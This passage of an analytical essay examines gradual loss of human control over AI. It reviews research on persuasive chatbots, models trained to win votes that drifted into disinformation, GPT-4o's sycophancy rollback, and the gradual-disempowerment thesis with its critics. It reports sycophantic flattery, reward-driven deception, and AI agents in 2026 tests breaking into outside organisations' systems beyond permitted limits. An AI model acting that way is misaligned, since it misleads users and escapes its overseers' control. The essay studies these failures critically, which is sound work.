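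The effects had mostly faded when the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics. Among the people who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a second donation. The participants were also paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes on each political conversation, and few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that much time. But people who use chatbots talk to them repeatedly, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

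### Competing for simulated audiences

Unlike the commercial models in those experiments, the models in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) were trained to win an audience's votes. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, comparing two messages at a time. El and Zou then trained the two models on whichever message the majority preferred. In one version, they also trained the models to predict the audience's reasons. They had instructed the models to be truthful throughout.

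The clearest result came from Qwen's social media posts. After training, the model won 57.5 per cent of its contests against the untrained version, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. El and Zou report this as a 188.6 per cent increase, which is correct but sounds more alarming than about 32 extra posts in a test of 1,024. The errors could be small, as in a post by the trained model that gave 80 deaths in a bombing where the news story had reported at least 78.

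The evidence from sales is weaker. Llama's share of misleading pitches rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, or about three more pitches in 1,024. Three checks of the untrained model gave results between 1.8 and 2.5 per cent, so the rise could easily be noise. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 per cent increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7 per cent. For elections, the abstract likewise pairs one model's vote gain with the other model's disinformation figure.

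Training sometimes reduced harmful content or left it unchanged. Llama's posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and education instead of by biography, election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Populist language and misleading sales pitches increased with both kinds of audience description.

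A simulation like this can show that a reward for winning is enough to produce some false statements, even when nobody asks for them and the instructions forbid them. Researchers can also repeat it with a different model or audience, which they can't do with an election. But the simulation can't show how often real people would reward the falsehoods, because the simulated customers saw two pitches once and had no chance to respond later. One trained model made up the claim that a sports watch had a silicone case. A real buyer who found that the case was made of something else could return it and leave an angry review.

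El and Zou tested one result on people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms the gain in appeal, but the test didn't measure whether buyers would notice deception later. El and Zou also point out that AI assistants may increasingly shop for people, which would make a simulated customer quite realistic.

In an audit published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues studied Twitter's ranking system, which selected posts for engagement, such as clicks, likes and replies. They compared the posts it showed users with those the users would have seen in chronological order, and asked the users about both. The ranking system showed more angry posts and more hostility towards the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users slightly preferred the system's choices overall, but not its choice of political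 posts.

Engagement was therefore a fair proxy for what people wanted to read in general, but a poor one for which political posts they wanted. The researchers also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more posts from their own side. The audit compares what people saw, so it can't test Russell's claim that years of an engagement-ranked feed changed their politics.

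### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. In its first statement, quoted in the OpenAI community forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

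OpenAI had several opportunities to catch the problem. The model did well on automated tests, but none of them tested for flattery. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers than to the testers' vague unease. Christiano had expected critics in his scenario to be in the same position as these testers.

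OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later promised to test for flattery before each release and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics are good.

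This supports Shulman's expectation that people would use their remaining control to reverse such damage, though the conditions were very favourable. OpenAI had kept the old version and could replace the model for everyone at once, without anyone else's agreement. The Skolts could not restore their tame reindeer so quickly. The flattery was also crude enough to notice within days. A milder version that pleased users without embarrassing the company might have lasted much longer, since a worse one had already passed the tests OpenAI relied on.

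The episode also involved some drift. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, and that the changes may have made the model flatter users only in combination. They included improvements to its memory and fresher data, neither of which had anything to do with approval. Winner had described the same pattern in whole technologies. A single product can therefore suffer from drift and a bad proxy at once, and it may be hard to tell how much each contributed. This description of the episode relies on OpenAI's own account, written within a week of the rollback.

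### What users approve of

The GPT-4o update raised the more general question of whether people reward answers that are bad for them. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had the data to investigate. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to examine 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 without showing the researchers what individual users had written. The study looked for conversations that might lead people to false beliefs, to moral judgements that were not their own, or to actions that conflicted with their values.

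Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative figure for a popular chatbot, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent about software.

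Claude mostly agreed with what users already suspected, for example that their relatives or the government were spying on them, and users then built on its agreement. It seldom invented the false beliefs itself. In other conversations, Claude wrote complete messages for people to send to partners or relatives. Some users returned to say they regretted sending them, and one cluster of complaints included the phrase "it wasn't me". People who had acted on false beliefs mostly continued to believe them.

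Most of these figures measure the risk of harm, because a researcher can rarely see from one conversation what a person did next. Signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations. That figure is probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report the harm. Another Claude model graded the conversations, and its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. This agreement is weaker than it sounds because the scale has only four levels.

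To learn what users thought, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of risk. The proportion of risky conversations in this set rose over the year, but the researchers could not say why. The group of people leaving ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust the chatbot with more personal matters.

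The researchers also tested a reward model that its makers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it still sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. A company that optimized its chatbot for such scores could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse. The study does not show that such optimization caused the cases it found, because developers use many other signals in training.

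The high ratings also have an innocent explanation. Someone in distress may be grateful for a kind reply, and a person who asks for a finished message may just want one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a robust desire to defer. If so, the rating correctly records what the user wanted, and the disagreement is over whether people should want it. Winner had the same difficulty with the man who really felt that he needed a garage door opener. A few users told Claude that they could not think for themselves or decide whether to shower or eat first. That looks like reverse adaptation, but a single conversation can't show whether they had managed better before.

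Human approval can still be a good target. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 on people's comparisons between answers. When working from a supplied text, it made up information in 21 per cent of answers, compared with 41 per cent for the original model. People also preferred its answers to those of a model more than 100 times larger. These comparisons are a much better measure of a good answer than a thumbs-up, because they came from hired workers who followed written instructions, while a thumbs-up comes from someone who may be lonely, angry or in a hurry.

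### From single systems to a society

The whimper scenario requires these failures to add up across a society until people can no longer correct them. No study has tested whether this happens. Every result so far concerns a single chatbot, platform or public service that people outside it could still judge. No one has checked whether the formal conditions for severe harm hold in an actual economy, either.

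Failures in individual AI systems may partly cancel out. Suppose two rival campaigns both use the AI from the 2026 experiments, and Bob talks to each. If they are equally persuasive, he may end up with the opinion he started with, because they push him in opposite directions. But across both conversations he will have heard about 74 factual claims, and if a fifth are wrong, that includes about 15 falsehoods. An election could therefore come out much as it would have without AI and still leave voters worse informed. Hackenburg and colleagues add that if every campaign has the same AI, influence may pass to the companies that build it, because they decide which positions it will argue.

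Voters could also end up better informed. Political campaigning was often misleading before AI, and some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders. The net effect depends on what the chatbots replace, which none of these experiments measured.

The evidence on correction is also limited. Hospital staff recognised gaming in the health service, and OpenAI noticed the flattery within days, but people could understand both failures once they looked. Christiano's claim concerns a later stage, when people depend on other AI systems to tell them whether anything is wrong. Anthropic's study already used one Claude model to grade the conversations of others, with people checking a sample of its grades. As long as people can check those grades competently, the study is an example of AI helping them find a problem.

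Researchers can't test the scenario by experimenting on a whole society, but they could track how failures are corrected over time. For each failure, they could record how long it took anyone to notice, whether a person or a machine noticed first, and whether people could confirm it without relying on another AI system. The scenario would become more plausible if failures took longer to notice as AI took over more of the work.

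## Gradual disempowerment and the institutional response to AI

People can notice and understand a failure but be unable to get it corrected because nobody with power has a reason to act. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could remove many of the reasons that people with power now have. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI replaces both, people could gradually lose influence over all three without any AI system trying to seize power.

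People control institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because institutions need them. An employer has to pay workers enough to keep them, and a government has to keep its taxpayers healthy enough to earn, even if nobody in charge cares about them. Kulveit and colleagues think people easily underestimate this influence because nobody has ever lived without it.

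### What AI takes away

In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. People are paid to grow, ship and brew coffee, and customers buy it with what they earn from their own work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. If AI can do nearly all the thinking that employers pay for, few other tasks may be left. Firms that insist on human decisions will lose business to faster competitors. People will also stop training for work they expect AI to do, which makes their replacement more likely.

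Most of this is drift, since each firm has a narrow reason for its choice and, like the Skolt herders, has to keep up with the others. Proxy optimization occurs where firms already profit from harming people, because AI can pursue those profits more effectively. AI could also replace people more completely than earlier technologies did; Skolts who gave up herding, for example, could at least look for paid work.

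Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture, treating ideas and customs as competitors for followers. Some spread because they are useful, like recipes, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. An ideology that ruins its followers eventually has no one left to pass it on, but AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's work could keep it going without human followers. Searching for engaging content is ordinary proxy optimization, but removing this limit on the harm an ideology can do would be new.

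Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Nobody planned this, so it has an element of drift. But it is weak evidence for a culture that does without people, because Sydney spread through users and journalists who found it fascinating.

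States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Following the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed governments towards public schooling and wider political rights. The need also limited rulers, because police officers and soldiers can refuse orders. An automated security service would remove that limit, and a government could adopt one only to cut crime.

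"Gradual Disempowerment" cites as evidence states that live on oil revenue and so have less need to listen to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. In a 2011 study that followed countries over long periods, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make countries more authoritarian. Established institutions may therefore outlast the need that helped create them, though every oil state has still needed human soldiers and officials.

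Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state may not be able to correct a failing economy, because the economy also influences the state. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to shape both laws and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem from the economy to the state. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer need wages, but they depend on the government, which depends much less on them.

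### Losing control without a bad proxy

Kulveit and colleagues say that society can drift away from human interests even while every AI system follows its specified goals. For example, suppose a government cares only about revenue and taxes income at 30 per cent. Spending $10,000 on a citizen's education raises her lifetime income by $50,000, so the government gets back $15,000 in tax and builds schools. Then AI takes over much of the skilled work, and the same education raises her income by only $20,000. The government gets back just $6,000, so it closes the schools.

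Revenue used to be a fair proxy for citizens' welfare because educated citizens paid more tax. AI broke that link, although the revenue figures remained accurate and the government searched no harder for revenue than before. This resembles extremal failure, except that the proxy failed because the world changed, not because a search pushed into unfamiliar cases. Control can therefore be lost slowly even when people choose a good proxy and optimize it no harder than they always have.

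Gradual disempowerment may not require a proxy. It can also happen through drift in Winner's sense. For example, a ministry that sincerely wants to treat people well might let AI decide benefit appeals because it is quicker and fairer. Twenty years later, every decision may still be good, but nobody at the ministry can judge an appeal, so nobody would notice if the decisions got worse.

Subramanyam Sahoo gives measurement a larger role in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026). Sahoo argues that once AI systems allocate resources by what attracts attention, human deliberation looks like a wasteful delay, and institutions "rationally optimize it away". Such an institution would count the time deliberation takes without counting the mistakes it prevents.

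The whimper scenario depends much more on deception than the 2025 account, in which citizens might know exactly what is wrong but have nothing the government needs.

### Would everyone lose control?

The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. Even if wages disappear, people will still own the companies and machines and receive the income. If AI systems earned wages, cheap copying might drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax the rest. The essay therefore predicts that a few owners and officials will end up with most of the power. It asks why the leaders of a few countries and companies would let competition ruin them when truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them cooperate.

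Defenders of the thesis answer that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that people without wages cannot recover if they lose their savings. They also doubt that formal power guarantees real power. Britain collects its taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. Critics reply that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed.

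Whether people stay in charge depends largely on how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to do so. Suppose two rival companies use equally good AI, but only one insists that its managers must be able to overrule it. If that slows the company down and the stronger rival takes the whole market, the cautious company won't survive. If both companies can survive, or a law imposes the same rule on both, the managers can keep control.

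*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that people could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment in the meantime. Shulman makes a similar objection to the whimper scenario, and both arguments share a weakness, since people must be able to tell whether the AI systems' help is good. The essay finds one version of the thesis worth considering, where AI is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power, and compares this version to Christiano's whimper.

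It may make little difference to an ordinary citizen whether a few owners hold the power or nobody does. But it does affect the remedy, because a legislature can regulate a few owners if it acts while it still has power over them.

A forum post, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions the argument's starting premise. Kulveit and colleagues call present institutions "fairly aligned" with people, while conceding that institutions often fail people. If institutions already serve people worse than this description suggests, the feedback that is supposed to correct them may be too weak for the proposed remedies to work.

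### Accumulating risk and the critique of August 2026

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a scenario in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In her illustration, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, economic instability and rights violations make one another worse. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people can no longer agree on which information to trust.

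The structure resembles Winner's drift, since separate harms interact in ways nobody intended. But weakness does not have to end in permanent collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention and adaptation would fail for people living in very different places and circumstances.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks that both slow scenarios leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. remain technological determinists, because the societies they describe slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops in their scenarios only make matters worse. He cites Winner's 1977 book for the determinist view, though Winner was examining that view more than defending it.

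Jedlička's alternative starts from the idea that people act on what they believe about a situation. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and fear of AI can change how governments treat the technology before the feared harm arrives. Beliefs can also lead to organised action. The Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, English farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička expects skilled professionals to organise better than earlier displaced workers did, and imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the technology and radicals who want to stop it.

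Early decisions can also lock a technology into one path. Britain settled its railway "gauge war" by an act of Parliament in 1846, and the choice between publishing AI models and keeping them closed may have equally lasting effects. Jedlička doubts Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that the loss of control would be "global and permanent", because the United States, the European Union and China regulate AI so differently. He also expects some people to grow attached to AI companions, as children in one study did to robots within days, and others to rebel against machines that seem to limit their freedom.

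Jedlička calls the possible result a "social singularity", an upheaval caused by the expectation that AI will soon transform everything. The upheaval could redirect or stop AI development before the transformation happens, which would make the prediction self-defeating, as Merton had said public predictions can be. He does not claim that resistance will succeed. A failed revolt might strengthen the existing order, and a slow loss of control might continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

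His argument is strongest against the claim that every country will follow the same path, but several of his mechanisms could also speed up the loss. Lock-in makes a bad arrangement harder to leave, and people who love their AI companions may defend the companies that make them. His historical examples are also mixed, and he concedes that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect.

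The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI because the studios still needed scripts. Kulveit and colleagues predict that AI will remove this kind of leverage, and that automated security services could stop protests before they grow. Opposition may therefore have to come early, while the people who stand to lose are still needed. That is difficult if, as Winner argued, those people don't yet know that they stand to lose.

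### Remedies in 1977 and 2025

Kulveit and colleagues agree with Winner about participation, and want faster and more representative democratic procedures. They also want, as he does, systems that non-experts can understand, and propose requiring this of AI in areas such as law. But they warn that giving citizens more direct power leaves the state more exposed if AI is already shaping what citizens want.

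Winner wanted people to depend less on their systems, while Kulveit and colleagues want institutions to keep needing people, or at least to serve them even when they are no longer needed. They suggest taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work in important fields and limiting what AI systems may own or decide. They expect such limits to work only temporarily at best, because companies will try harder to get around a rule when the use it forbids is more valuable.

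Winner's demand for reversible technology has no close counterpart in the 2025 paper, which calls for research to identify the points beyond which people can no longer recover their influence. A version of his epistemological Luddism would help find these points. If the ministry switched off its appeals system for two weeks each year, except for urgent cases, it would learn whether its staff could still do the work.

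Winner also differs from Kulveit and colleagues on measurement. Kulveit and colleagues propose to track AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. Winner had warned that people adapt to whatever an institution measures. A ministry required to have humans make 80 per cent of its decisions could hire clerks to click "approve" on the AI's answers. The figures would be most reliable if nobody were rewarded for meeting them, but people would then have little reason to improve them.

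### AI as an aid to steering

Winner doubted that artificial intelligence would help people understand society as a whole (pp. 287–288). Kulveit and colleagues are more hopeful, and recommend better forecasting tools and AI delegates to represent people's interests.

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a trial of AI-assisted deliberation in *Science* in 2024. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted statements that their group might support, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups became less divided.

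The system still optimizes a proxy, because it selects the statement it predicts people will endorse. A vague statement might win wide support by avoiding the hardest question, although independent judges rated the AI's statements as clearer and more informative. The trial shows that AI can help people find out what they agree on, but like the citizens' panels on nanotechnology, it gives them no power to make a government act on that agreement.

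In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave participants an AI assistant to consult while forecasting future events. The participants' forecasts were about a quarter more accurate than those of a control group that used a weaker model. People improved by a similar amount when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident and to neglect how often such events usually happen, so the benefit did not clearly depend on the quality of its advice. The researchers could also check the answers soon afterward, which is not possible for a forecast about who will hold power in thirty years.

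Both tools do particular tasks well, which is roughly what Winner said about the tools of his own time. Tools have improved enormously since then, but neither trial tested whether people better understood their society as a whole.

### Barn doors in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic halted its external hacking tests and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. After further incidents, OpenAI announced a wider pause in September. It also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits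 in internal tests.

The pauses fit Winner's joke about "barndoor closure", since they came after the intrusions. But the companies took weeks to respond, whereas governments took half a century to deal with leaded petrol. Shelving the new model also prevented whatever harm its release might have caused.

Governments have mostly tried to make companies take precautions. On 29 September, six technology companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits. In August, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, and it can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

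| Measure | When it acts | Does it address slow loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Training pauses | After an incident | No |
| Shelving a model | Before release, if tests reveal a problem | No |
| Company controls and audits | Before harm, if they look for the right problem | Hardly, because they examine one company at a time |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Risk assessment before harm, fines after a breach | Partly, where they cover manipulation |
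| EU duty of human oversight in high-risk uses | Before and during use | Partly, by keeping people involved in decisions |

The EU's duty of human oversight comes closest to what Kulveit and colleagues propose. It will require that a person be able to understand and overrule AI systems used in areas such as hiring, education and the courts. But in July the EU postponed it for most of these uses until December 2027. Even then, an overseer who approves everything could formally satisfy the rule, and the rule does nothing to preserve the jobs and taxes that give people leverage.

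Companies and regulators have an obvious moment to act after an intrusion, because it happens on a particular date and the victim complains. Gradual disempowerment provides no such moment, but a legislature could set one in advance. For example, it could decide that it must review how it funds and staffs public services if taxes on wages fall below a third of government revenue. The threshold would be arbitrary, but it would force a decision while the government still depended on its taxpayers.
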